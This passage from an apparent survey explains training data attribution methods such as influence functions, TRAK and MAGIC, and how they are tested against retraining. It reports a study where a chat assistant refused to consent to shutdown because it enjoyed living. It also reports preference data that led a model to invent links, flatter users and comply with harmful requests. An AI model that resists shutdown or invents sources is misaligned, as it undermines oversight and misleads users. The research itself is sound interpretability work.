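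Neither measure is right for every purpose. Deleting one duplicate doesn't reduce performance, so its Shapley value of 0.2 poorly predicts the effect of deleting it. That value is still a reasonable basis for paying the two people who supplied the copies, but only for that dataset. *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) calls this dependence on one dataset a fundamental limitation, and one that adds a lot of computation where new data arrive regularly.

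### The influence function, step by step

Influence scores come from influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and Koh and Liang (2017) adapted to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. The method calculates how the trained model would respond to a tiny change in an example's weight, then extrapolates linearly to estimate the effect of setting that weight to zero, which is equivalent to removing the example.

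1. Training minimises the average loss R(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(z_i; θ). At the minimum, θ̂, the gradient of R is zero.
2. Give example z a small extra weight ε. The new minimum θ_ε satisfies ∇R(θ_ε) + ε ∇ℓ(z; θ_ε) = 0.
3. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε and then set ε to 0. The result is H (dθ/dε) + g = 0, where H is the Hessian of R and g is the gradient of the loss on z, both at θ̂. So dθ/dε = −H⁻¹g.
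4. Removing z means setting ε to −1/n, so the parameters move by about (1/n) H⁻¹g.
5. The validation loss changes by about its own gradient, g_V, multiplied by that movement.

influence score of z = (1/n) g_Vᵀ H⁻¹ g

The gradient g is large when the model fits z badly, so outliers tend to have large scores. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the other examples' resistance to the removal of z. When a small change in the parameters would sharply raise the losses on those examples, removing z cannot change the model much.

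The training data are again the five measurements 1, 2, 3, 2 and 12, with a validation point at 2. The loss on an entry z is ½(θ − z)², where the ½ cancels the factor of 2 from differentiation, so the gradient is θ − z and H is 1. The trained model is θ̂ = 4, and its validation loss is 2. The validation gradient is 4 − 2 = 2, and the gradient on the 12 is 4 − 12 = −8. The influence score of the 12 is therefore (1/5) × 2 × (−8) = −3.2.

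| Entry removed | Predicted change in loss | True change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.2 | +1.78 |
| One of the 2s | +0.8 | +1.13 |
| 3 | +0.4 | +0.53 |
| 12 | −3.2 | −2.0 |

The scores rank the entries correctly but have the wrong magnitudes. For the 12, the formula implies a final loss of −1.2, but a squared error can't be negative. Two approximations cause these errors, and they err in opposite directions.

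The formula moves the model by −8/5 = −1.6, to 2.4, but the true new mean is 2. The estimate is off because it uses the curvature of all five entries when only four remain. Those four supply 4/5 of the curvature, so dividing −1.6 by 4/5 gives the correct movement of −2. Koh and Liang include this correction in their derivation, then drop it because it is negligible when n is large.

The formula also approximates the validation loss with a straight line of slope 2, but the real curve flattens as the model approaches 2. Correcting only the curvature makes the prediction worse, at 2 × (−2) = −4.0. Correcting only the straight-line approximation gives −1.92, because the true loss at 2.4 is 0.08. Correcting both gives −2.0.

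Most of the formula's error comes from removing a fifth of the data. If the dataset held 100 copies of each entry, removing one copy of the 12 would change the loss by −0.0319, and the formula predicts −0.0320. Koh and Liang found a similarly close match between predicted and actual changes for a logistic regression trained on 55,000 handwritten digits.

The scores in the example add up to zero, counting both 2s. This happens at any true minimum of the average loss, because the examples' gradients sum to zero there. Even an error-free dataset will therefore contain examples with negative scores, so a negative score alone is weak evidence of a wrong label.

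### Avoiding the inverse Hessian

A model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries. For a million parameters, that is a trillion entries, or 4 terabytes at four bytes each, and the computation needed to invert the matrix grows with p³. Practical methods approximate the inverse, leave it out, or estimate the training example's contribution another way.

| Method | What it drops | Main cost | What it gains |
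|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA | Precision, since it samples examples and stops early | Thousands of products with the Hessian per validation set | Avoids storing the Hessian |
| K-FAC | Curvature that links different layers | One extra pass over the data | Cheap inversion in large networks |
| EK-FAC | The same links between layers | Two extra passes | A closer fit within each layer |
| DataInf | The difference between averaging inverses and inverting an average | One gradient per example | A closed formula |
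| Plain gradient product | All curvature | One gradient per example | Speed and simplicity |
| TracIn | All curvature | One gradient per example at each checkpoint | A record of several stages of training |
| Datamodels | Interactions between examples | Very many retrainings | Effects measured by real retraining |
| TRAK | Non-linear behaviour, and detail lost in compression | Several trained models | An estimate like a datamodel's from far fewer runs |
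| SOURCE | Changes within each segment of training | A few checkpoints and their curvature | Validity for unfinished and multi-stage training |
| MAGIC | Effects that are not proportional to the change in weight | A walk back through the whole training run for each query | The exact derivative |

Methods that keep the Hessian compute s = H⁻¹g_V once and reuse it for every example, scoring each one by the dot product of s with that example's gradient, divided by n.

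LiSSA, which Koh and Liang use, finds s by repeating the update s ← g_V + s − H_j s, where H_j is the Hessian of the loss on one randomly chosen example. Calculating H_j s takes about as much computation as a gradient and doesn't require writing out H_j. With a single parameter, a curvature of 0.5 and g_V = 1, the updates give 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching the exact solution, 1/0.5 = 2. The updates diverge if the curvature is too large, so users have to scale the loss down first. Ten repeats of 5,000 updates were enough for the handwritten digits.

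K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, treats each layer separately. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. K-FAC approximates that part with two matrices of a million entries each, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. Inverting these two matrices is enough to invert the whole approximation. EK-FAC adds a step that re-estimates the curvature along each eigenvector of the approximation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to large language models. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues found that the extra step did not clearly improve their results, and kept to K-FAC.

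The exact calculation averages the examples' curvature matrices and then inverts the average. DataInf, which Kwon and colleagues published in 2024 for models fine-tuned with a small number of added parameters, instead inverts each matrix with a simple formula and then averages the inverses. Changing the order introduces an error. For the numbers 1 and 3, for example, the inverse of the average is 0.5, but the average of the inverses is 0.67. The error grows as the curvatures differ more, and Yang and colleagues warn that it can be significant.

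These scores can perform badly at finding mislabelled examples. In *Outlier Gradient Analysis*, Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network on 250 points, 20 of them mislabelled, and used several scores to flag the wrong labels. Flagging nothing would have classified 92 per cent of the points correctly as sound or mislabelled. The exact Hessian classified 90 per cent correctly, and LiSSA, DataInf and TracIn each managed 82 per cent.

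### Doing without curvature

The plain gradient product, g_V · g, is the influence score without the inverse Hessian. A training step of size η on z lowers the validation loss by about η g_V · g, which is the first term of the one-step formula that Wang and colleagues used to compare datasets, applied to a single example. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds up such terms over several checkpoints saved during training. It estimates how much training on z lowered the validation loss in the original run, not what would happen if someone retrained without z.

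Yang and colleagues defend the plain product, computed only on the final model. They point out that the Hessian is usually damped, meaning that a constant λ is added to every curvature so that the matrix has an inverse. When λ is large, the damped inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so including the Hessian makes little difference. They also say that summing over checkpoints, as TracIn does, can cancel useful signals of opposite sign.

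But accounting for curvature can change whether an example seems helpful or harmful. Suppose a model has two parameters, with a curvature of 10 along the first and 1 along the second. Let g_V be (1, 1) and g be (3, −1). The plain product is 3 − 1 = 2, so the example seems helpful. With the inverse Hessian, the sum is 3/10 − 1/1 = −0.7, so it seems harmful. Damping changes the sum to 3/(10 + λ) − 1/(1 + λ), which is positive when λ exceeds 3.5. Whether the example seems helpful or harmful therefore depends on λ, which the user chose for numerical convenience.

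Koh and Liang saw the same problem when they trained a model to tell 1s from 7s. Many training images with the test image's label were harmful, but without the Hessian, every image with that label looked helpful and every other image looked harmful.

The experimental evidence on this point conflicts. Yang and colleagues found that the plain product and the influence score agreed almost perfectly for a logistic regression on 150 two-dimensional points. With a small neural network, the plain product separated mislabelled points more clearly. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, also used a logistic regression, but on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. They found that the effect of one gradient step and the inverse-Hessian estimate gave almost unrelated rankings, with a Kendall's tau of 0.043 (1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones).

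The number of parameters probably explains the conflict. A logistic regression on two-dimensional points has three parameters, while one on FashionMNIST has thousands, so there are far more directions in which curvature can reorder the examples. The plain product may still detect wrong labels well, but it is not a reliable substitute for the influence score. Yang and colleagues add that it can fail on under-trained models, whose gradients are noisy.

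### Regression on retrained models

A datamodel estimates each training example's contribution without using derivatives. The experimenter trains many models on random subsets of the data, records each model's output on a chosen test example, and fits a linear regression that predicts this output from which training examples were in the subset. Each training example has one coefficient, which measures its average effect across many subsets and seeds. Because there are as many coefficients as training examples, the regression needs a very large number of training runs.

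TRAK (Park et al., 2023) is designed to make similar predictions using a few trained models. It replaces each network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters. It then multiplies every gradient by a random matrix, which compresses millions of numbers into a few thousand while roughly preserving dot products. This makes the curvature matrix small enough to invert. Finally, TRAK averages the results over the models.

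Researchers often evaluate these methods with the linear datamodeling score. They retrain the model on random subsets of the training data, add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset, and calculate the rank correlation between these sums and the retrained models' outputs. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used 100 subsets and retrained on each 5 to 100 times to average out randomness in training.

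### Differentiating through the training run

Unrolling calculates how a change in one example's weight passes through every step of training. Let u_k be the derivative of the parameters at step k with respect to the weight of z. One step of gradient descent on a batch of B examples gives

u_(k+1) = u_k − η H_k u_k − (η/B) g_k

where H_k is the Hessian on the batch, and the last term appears only when the batch contains z. Each use of z displaces the parameters, and the curvature at each later step shrinks or stretches the displacement.

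Unrolling remains valid when training stops early. If the five-number model starts at 0 with a learning rate of 0.5 and stops after one step on the full dataset, the gradient of the average loss is −4 and the model ends at 2. If the 12 had no weight, the gradient would be −1.6 and the model would end at 0.8, a change of −1.2. Unrolling gives exactly this change, while the influence formula, applied at 2 as if that were the minimum, gives (1/5) × (2 − 12) = −2.0.

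*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that unrolling can also account for the optimiser and the order of the batches. But unrolling requires the parameters from every training step, which is impractical for a large model. SOURCE, a method by Bae, Lin and colleagues, divides training into segments and assumes that gradients and curvature stay roughly constant within each. It uses EK-FAC to approximate the curvature and needed only six checkpoints in their experiments. It predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods, especially for models that had not converged or had been trained on one dataset after another.

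*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids these simplifications by working backwards through the training run to compute the exact derivative of a model's output with respect to each training example's weight. To test the method, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1 per cent subsets of an image classifier's training data and retrained. MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the retrained models' actual losses, against 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter language model, MAGIC reached 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance.

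Part of that lead comes from a difference in the task. Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the initial parameters and the data order, and predicted how that particular model would have turned out. Earlier methods predict the average over many random seeds, so some of their measured error was variation between seeds, which they were not designed to predict.

MAGIC also needs smooth training, in which doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training recipes fail this condition, and Ilyas and Engstrom suggest replacing them with smoother versions. That changes the learner, so the scores describe the new recipe and may not hold for the old one. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) likewise reports that whether the scores are valid depends on the training recipe.

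*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that one backward pass through training can predict the effect of removing any subset of the training data, but each new test example needs another pass. Sindlinger and colleagues left SOURCE and MAGIC out of their comparison because neither scales well to many queries.

### Where deep networks depart from the theory

The derivation of the influence function assumes that the parameters are at a minimum of the training loss, where the gradient is zero. Engineers usually stop training a deep network before it reaches one, to save computation or to avoid memorisation. If training resumed, the parameters would change even with no example removed, so retraining from that point without an example z mixes the effect of removing z with the effect of extra training.

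The Hessian may also have no inverse. When a network has more parameters than examples, its parameters can usually change in some directions without altering any training prediction. The curvature along those directions is zero, so inverting the Hessian would mean dividing by zero. Curvature along other directions can be negative. Damping makes the calculation possible, but it changes what the formula estimates. Koh and Liang tested a damped version on an image network that had only 2,616 parameters and had not converged. The predicted and true changes still had a correlation of 0.86.

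The trained model also depends on the random seed, so the leave-one-out effect is a distribution of possible changes. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, propose predicting the whole distribution. They find examples whose removal changes the distribution's shape but not necessarily its mean, an effect that averaging would miss. They also show that influence functions emerge as a limit of unrolling, without assuming that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum). This justifies using the formula in deep learning better than the original derivation does.

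Most methods score a group of examples by adding up its members' scores. The two duplicates have leave-one-out effects that add up to 0, although removing both worsens the result by 0.4. When scores are positive, the sum can instead be too high because it counts the same information several times. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores a whole group by how much more uncertain a prediction becomes without it, so near-duplicates add little to the score. The measure has no sign, and the form calculated in the paper depends on the inputs but not the labels, so it can show which examples inform a prediction but not which ones harm it.

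### Tests against retraining

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested how much these departures matter. They began with a small network for classifying iris flowers, for which they could compute the exact Hessian. Influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the results of retraining when the network was trained with weight decay, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Because the Hessian was exact, better approximations of its inverse could not have raised these correlations.

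The correlation was lower for larger networks. For the hardest test image in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters, 0.51 for one with 44,000 and 0.22 for the 50-layer ResNet50. Weight decay did not always help, and some networks scored higher without it on the photographs of CIFAR-10. Each of these figures comes from one test image and 40 training images, so small differences mean little, but the overall decline with network size is clear.

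On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues doubted whether retraining was a fair standard there. When they continued training on all the data for two more epochs, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68, a change that could easily obscure the effect of removing one image. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined the procedures used in such tests in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023). According to Yang and colleagues, they suggested that unstable validation may explain the poor results better than non-convexity does.

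Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, offered a more constructive reply. They split the gap between influence scores and retraining into five parts:

- Retraining starts from random parameters, while the formula starts from the trained model.
- Damping keeps the parameters close to where they were.
- Retraining continues unfinished training.
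- The formula extends a straight line where the true response curves.
- The program solves for the inverse Hessian only approximately.

The straight line and the approximate solution contributed little. Most of the gap came from the differences in starting point, damping and convergence, which are differences in what is being estimated. Bae, Ng and colleagues therefore defined the quantity that influence scores do estimate, the proximal Bregman response function. It starts from the trained parameters θ_s and finds the θ that minimises

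(1/n) Σ D_i(θ, θ_s) − (1/n) ℓ(z; θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ_s‖²

D_i measures how far the prediction on training example i has moved from its current value. The second term rewards a higher loss on z, and the third penalises changes to the parameters. In effect, the model forgets z while otherwise changing as little as possible.

One study removed 20 random examples, one at a time, from the training data of several MNIST networks and compared the influence scores with three standards. The table gives the rank correlations.

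| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained model | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 examples, the correlations with retraining from scratch are indistinguishable from zero. Agreement with the new standard is strong for every network except LeNet, where the linear correlation is still 0.93.

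Later work has largely adopted this account. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents the new function as a way to avoid the unrealistic assumptions of the original formula, which it says performs poorly in practice. *Steering by Influence* (2026) repeats that the usual damped calculation gives the exact influence on this different quantity. Strictly, that calculation uses the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that omits the part responsible for negative curvature.

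In their reply, Bae, Ng and colleagues defend the calculation, but for a narrower use. They argue that finding mislabelled or influential examples doesn't require an accurate forecast of retraining, which is reasonable if a person will check the flagged examples. But someone who plans to trim a dataset and train a new model from scratch needs that forecast, and the table in the reply gives no evidence that influence scores provide it for single examples.

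### Choosing the counterfactual

Li, Zhao and colleagues extend this argument to every kind of score. They say influence has a definite meaning only once a researcher specifies the behaviour to explain, the change to the example, and the training process that follows the change. Two methods can therefore disagree because one is inaccurate or because they estimate different quantities.

To separate these causes, they used the FashionMNIST model, whose loss has a single minimum, and computed the counterfactuals precisely. They varied one choice at a time:

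| Choice varied | Rankings compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss against the raw score of the correct class | 0.408 |
| Behaviour | Loss against the correct class's lead over its nearest rival | 0.747 |
| Change | Removal against a very small increase in weight | 0.980 |
| Change | Removal against a large increase in weight | 0.771 |
| Training process | One gradient step against five | 0.957 |
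| Training process | One gradient step against the inverse-Hessian response | 0.043 |

A tau of 0.408 means the two rankings order about 70 per cent of pairs the same way. None of the disagreement comes from approximation, so a better solver would not remove it.

The choice of behaviour also matters in practice, and the best choice differs between methods. Li, Zhao and colleagues tested how well methods detect wrong labels on CIFAR-10 images with a fifth of the labels wrong. On their scale, random ranking scores about 0.2 and perfect ranking scores 1. Replacing the loss with the raw score of the correct class raised TracIn from 0.35 to 0.60 but lowered LiSSA from 0.54 to 0.42. Most comparisons use the loss for every method, so they can rank the methods in the wrong order.

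Some learners also influence the data they see next, as a recommendation system does when its suggestions affect what people click. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues that removing an early example from such a learner's data also changes the later examples. A score calculated from the recorded data holds those later examples fixed, so it misses that part of the effect.

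## Explaining a model's behaviour by its training data

When a model gives a strange answer, its developers may want to know which training examples caused it. They can find out by computing influence scores with the loss on that one answer in place of the validation loss. Researchers call the prompt and its answer a query. Each training example's score measures how much it raised or lowered the probability of the answer, and the explanation is a list of examples ranked from highest score to lowest.

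Most interpretability research looks for explanations inside the network, in its parameters or in the signals between its layers. A list of training examples ranked by their influence on an output can distinguish between explanations that fit the same output, though it doesn't reveal the mechanism. For example, a chatbot that solves a sum may have memorised the solution from a web page or learned a general method, and the highest-ranked examples should differ between the two cases.

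### From image classifiers to language models

In 2017 Koh and Liang used the method to compare two classifiers that told dogs from fish. For the first, which worked on raw pixels, the most influential training images were those whose pixels were closest to the test image. Training images of fish mostly helped it recognise a fish, and images of dogs mostly made it worse at this. The second classifier used features from a pre-trained network and depended much less on pixel similarity, and its fifth most helpful training image for one photograph of a fish was a dog.

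They also used the scores to explain mistakes. They deleted 20 of the 24 children under ten from a set of hospital records. Three of the four who remained had returned to hospital after treatment. A model trained on the remaining patients made wrong predictions for many children. For one of these mistakes, each of the four had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient. In a third experiment, they used influence to design changes to training images that were too small for a person to see but made the retrained model misclassify a chosen test image.

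*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* extended influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model previously studied this way had 300 million. One query was an answer in which a chat assistant refused to consent to being shut down because it enjoyed living and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training passages shared short strings of words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning; one was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's crew prepares to leave the computer Hal behind, and another top passage described a man close to death in a desert. Both had few words in common with the answer but shared its theme of wanting to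 go on living.

Influence was usually spread over many passages, which suggests that the models were not simply copying a few of them. A passage's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order from the query. For the shutdown query, the researchers scored only text from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The assistant was later fine-tuned on example conversations, so they could not have found a fine-tuning example that taught it to talk this way.

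### Looking up answers or working them out

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence scores to study how models answer simple mathematical questions. They put 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions to each of two Cohere Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, slopes of lines and linear equations. Ranking the whole pretraining corpus for a single question takes about as much computation as pretraining, so they scored a sample of 5 million documents of 512 tokens each.

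They then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question's answer.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

The larger model's figure for facts is probably lower because it was asked more obscure questions, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened. The sample did contain answers to many of the reasoning steps. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a keyword search found such answers in documents outside the top 500.

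The documents that ranked highly for influence on reasoning questions often showed how to solve them. Formulas or code for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, while most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a procedure from many worked examples and were not retrieving stored answers.

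They acknowledge that each answer may instead have come from a rare document outside the sample. They think this unlikely for sums with small numbers, and the pattern across slope questions supports this view. In a separate check on a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, removing the most influential documents and retraining lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. But they did not retrain the Command R models without the slope documents, so the only evidence that those documents mattered is their scores and their apparent relevance.

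A training example's apparent relevance to a human reader is weak evidence that it shaped the model's behaviour, especially since influence scores have a mixed record on language models. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tested. They attributed this to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, fine-tuning that may not have converged, and the fact that a change in parameters need not produce a matching change in behaviour.

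### A test with a known cause

In 2026 Sindlinger and colleagues published a test in which they knew where the relevant training data were. It has three steps:

1. Split the corpus into sentences that contain a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction, and sentences that do not.
2. Train one model on everything and a second on only the sentences without the property. Keep the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
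3. Rank training sentences by their influence on those questions, and count how many of the top ten come from the part withheld from the second model.

They tested four grammatical properties, using models with the GPT-2 architecture trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens of text from Common Corpus, a public collection. Each question is a pair of sentences, and the model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability.

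- Reflexives: "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself".
- Negative polarity items, words that usually need a negative: "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore".
- Quantifiers after "there": "There are few cars", not "There are all cars".
- Wh-islands: "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?".

For facts, they used a benchmark of 7,731 relations, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They counted a fact as learned if the model ranked the right answer first in three different phrasings. They trained one model on Common Corpus and another on Wikipedia, and tested each only on facts whose two names appeared together in at least ten sentences of its corpus. To remove a fact, they deleted every sentence containing both names. They also deleted sentences containing just one of the names, unless that name was very common.

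All three scoring methods compare gradients. GradSim is the plain gradient product, rescaled so that large gradients don't dominate. TrackStar corrects for curvature with a matrix estimated from compressed gradients, and K-FAC uses the two-matrix approximation to the Hessian. The researchers ranked each training sentence by its influence on the correct test sentence minus its influence on the wrong one. A sentence about injured boys would affect both sentences in the first pair above, so most of its influence would cancel.

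The table gives results for the largest models. Its last three columns show the percentage of the top ten that came from the withheld part.

| Property | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it | Questions kept | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
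| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Wh-islands | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 | Lowest | 35 | Close to TrackStar |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 | Lowest | 26 | Close to TrackStar |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical properties, and TrackStar did best on facts. GradSim easily beat TrackStar on wh-islands, although Sindlinger and colleagues call GradSim consistently the weakest.

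The exact rates are less certain than they appear in the table. In a hand-checked sample, only 62 per cent of the sentences the wh-island filter selected were wh-islands, and it missed 38 per cent of the real ones. Each model was also trained only once. On 103 reflexive pairs the filtered model was right where the full model was wrong, so some of the 354 changes in the expected direction may also be due to chance. When the researchers adjusted sentence probabilities for length, which changes the set of questions kept, K-FAC's rate for reflexives rose from 30.3 to 46.2 per cent, but the ranking of the three methods did not change.

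A developer investigating a strange answer may also have no matching wrong sentence to subtract. Ranking by the correct sentence alone worked nearly as well for quantifiers, wh-islands and facts, but much less well for reflexives and negative polarity items.

Many of the other sentences in the top ten were related to the property. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Sindlinger and colleagues describe a concurrent study by Dai and colleagues that tested such indirect evidence by retraining. Deleting the most influential sentences that the grammatical filters had not matched lowered accuracy more than deleting the same number at random, so at least some of these sentences affect what the model learns.

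Facts were much harder to remove than grammar. The full Common Corpus model got 113 of the tested facts right, and the filtered model still got 61 of those right. With Wikipedia, the filtered model still got 398 of 659 right. A model can apparently get many facts right without training on a sentence that states them, perhaps by giving a common answer of the right kind. The influential sentences fit this explanation. In K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent contained only one of the fact's two names and 19 per cent contained both. About 22 per cent were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these fragments to gradient rescaling, which gives a single name more weight in a very short sentence.

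### Stating a fact and causing an answer

The standard alternative to influence scores is BM25, a search-engine formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. It doesn't use the model. In Sindlinger and colleagues' test, BM25 recovered reflexives perfectly, but this was its easiest case because the researchers had found those sentences by searching for the reflexive words. It matched the best influence method on wh-islands and did worse on everything else. On facts, it was at a disadvantage because the test subtracted the false sentence from the true one. "Paris is in France" minus "Paris is in Germany" leaves only the country names, so a sentence that mentions France without Paris scores about as well as one that mentions both.

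*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), which introduced TrackStar, found that BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact. But TrackStar was better at finding passages that raised the probability of the model's answer when the model was trained on them for one more step.

These results are compatible because a passage can state a fact without having much effect on the answer. Suppose a model says that the capital of France is Paris. If an encyclopaedia entry and thousands of other pages state this, removing the entry would barely change the answer. Many sentences that mention Paris but not France may make "Paris" a more likely answer to any question about a European capital. BM25 will favour the entry, while an accurate influence score may favour the sentences that don't mention France. A reader who wants a source for the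 claim needs the entry, but a developer who wants to know why the model made it needs the passages that caused it. BM25 doesn't measure that effect, and would return the same list for a model that had never learned the fact.

This distinction doesn't excuse every failure of influence scores, as Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so it could have learned them only from known documents, and changed one property of the corpus at a time. In one task, each fact was a made-up function that always returns the same value. For a function described in N documents, they measured what share of those documents were among the N with the highest influence scores.

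With one document per function, TRAK found about 90 per cent of the documents and EK-FAC found 70 per cent. With 50 differently worded documents per function, TRAK fell below 10 per cent and EK-FAC fell to 45 per cent. Adding distractors, which were documents phrased exactly like the test question but about a different function, reduced TRAK to almost zero and also hurt EK-FAC. In a second task, with invented rules for sorting objects, no gradient-based method scored above 32 per cent. BM25 did well throughout because the function names and the objects' attributes were distinctive words. Increasing the number of different facts mattered much less than repeating each one.

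Part of this decline may not be an error. When 50 documents teach the same function, each has a leave-one-out effect near zero, as each of two duplicates would. The distractors may also have contributed to the answer. They did not state the fact, but they ended in the same value as the real function, so they trained the model to give that value in reply to that phrasing.

But Yu and colleagues also found a real fault in the scores. Only a few words in each document carry the fact, and the usual method averages over every word. The usual loss makes this worse because its gradient on a word predicted with probability p contains the factor 1 − p. This factor is 0.8 when p is 0.2 but only 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the words that state a well-learned fact contribute almost nothing to the score.

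They removed this factor by switching to a loss based on the odds, p/(1 − p), and then averaged the scores of only the ten highest-scoring words in each document. With distractors and 50 documents per function, the plain gradient product found 1 per cent of the right documents. The new loss alone raised this to 35 per cent, the ten-word average alone raised it to 30 per cent, and the two together raised it to 100 per cent.

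Retraining supported the change of loss. The researchers deleted the top-ranked documents for an existing set of real-world facts and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by 8 per cent with TRAK's original scores and by 40 per cent with the new loss. For EK-FAC, the two changes together increased the fall from 30 to 46 per cent. The original scores had missed documents that affected the model's answers, as well as documents that only stated the facts.

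### Inspecting preference data before training

All these methods start from a trained model. *Predictive Data Debugging* (June 2026), from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, describes a way to look for problems before training. It applies to preference data, which pairs each prompt with a chosen answer and a rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to make the chosen answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. The model may also learn to favour any other trait that distinguishes the chosen answers, such as length or flattery.

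Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) give the full method in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They run the prompts and answers through the pre-DPO model. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained for the purpose, converts the model's internal signals into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features match a recognisable concept, such as refusing a request. The researchers group related features and compare how often each group is active in chosen and rejected answers.

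Suppose that in one cluster of prompts about crime, refusal features are active in 20 per cent of the chosen answers and 60 per cent of the rejected ones, a gap of −40 points. If the gap in the rest of the data is −5 points, the difference between the two gaps is −35 points, which predicts that DPO will make the model refuse such prompts less often. In one version of the analysis, Bhalla and colleagues discard a result if the sign of this difference changes between two halves of the data.

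Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) had already used sparse autoencoders to describe preference data in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. Bhalla and colleagues tested such descriptions by training Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train the Olmo models from the research institute Ai2. Predictions about features across the whole dataset accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in how much those features actually changed (R² = 0.9). For predictions tied to a particular cluster of similar prompts, the figure was 58 per cent. These clusters often contain only about 0.1 per cent of the data. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so the figures don't show how well the predictions hold for unfamiliar prompts.

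| Found in the data | After training | Result of attempted fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answers that comply with harmful requests, often presented as fiction | The model refused fewer harmful requests | Refusals recovered, most consistently with a changed reward |
| Links in answers on sensitive topics | More links, nearly all of them invented | A partial but statistically reliable reduction |
| Praise for users who propose nonsensical physics | More praise on such prompts, though general flattery hardly changed | A reduction too small to be reliable |
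| Fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish | The model wrote it enthusiastically | A reduction too small to be reliable |
| Details that reveal which benchmark a question comes from | The model named the benchmark more often | A reduction too small to be reliable |

Training therefore confirmed the main findings, including some that nobody would have thought to test for. The researchers also planted a fault by adding mentions of goblins to a small part of the training data. The model then brought up goblins in about half its answers, and the researchers' interventions greatly reduced how often it did so.

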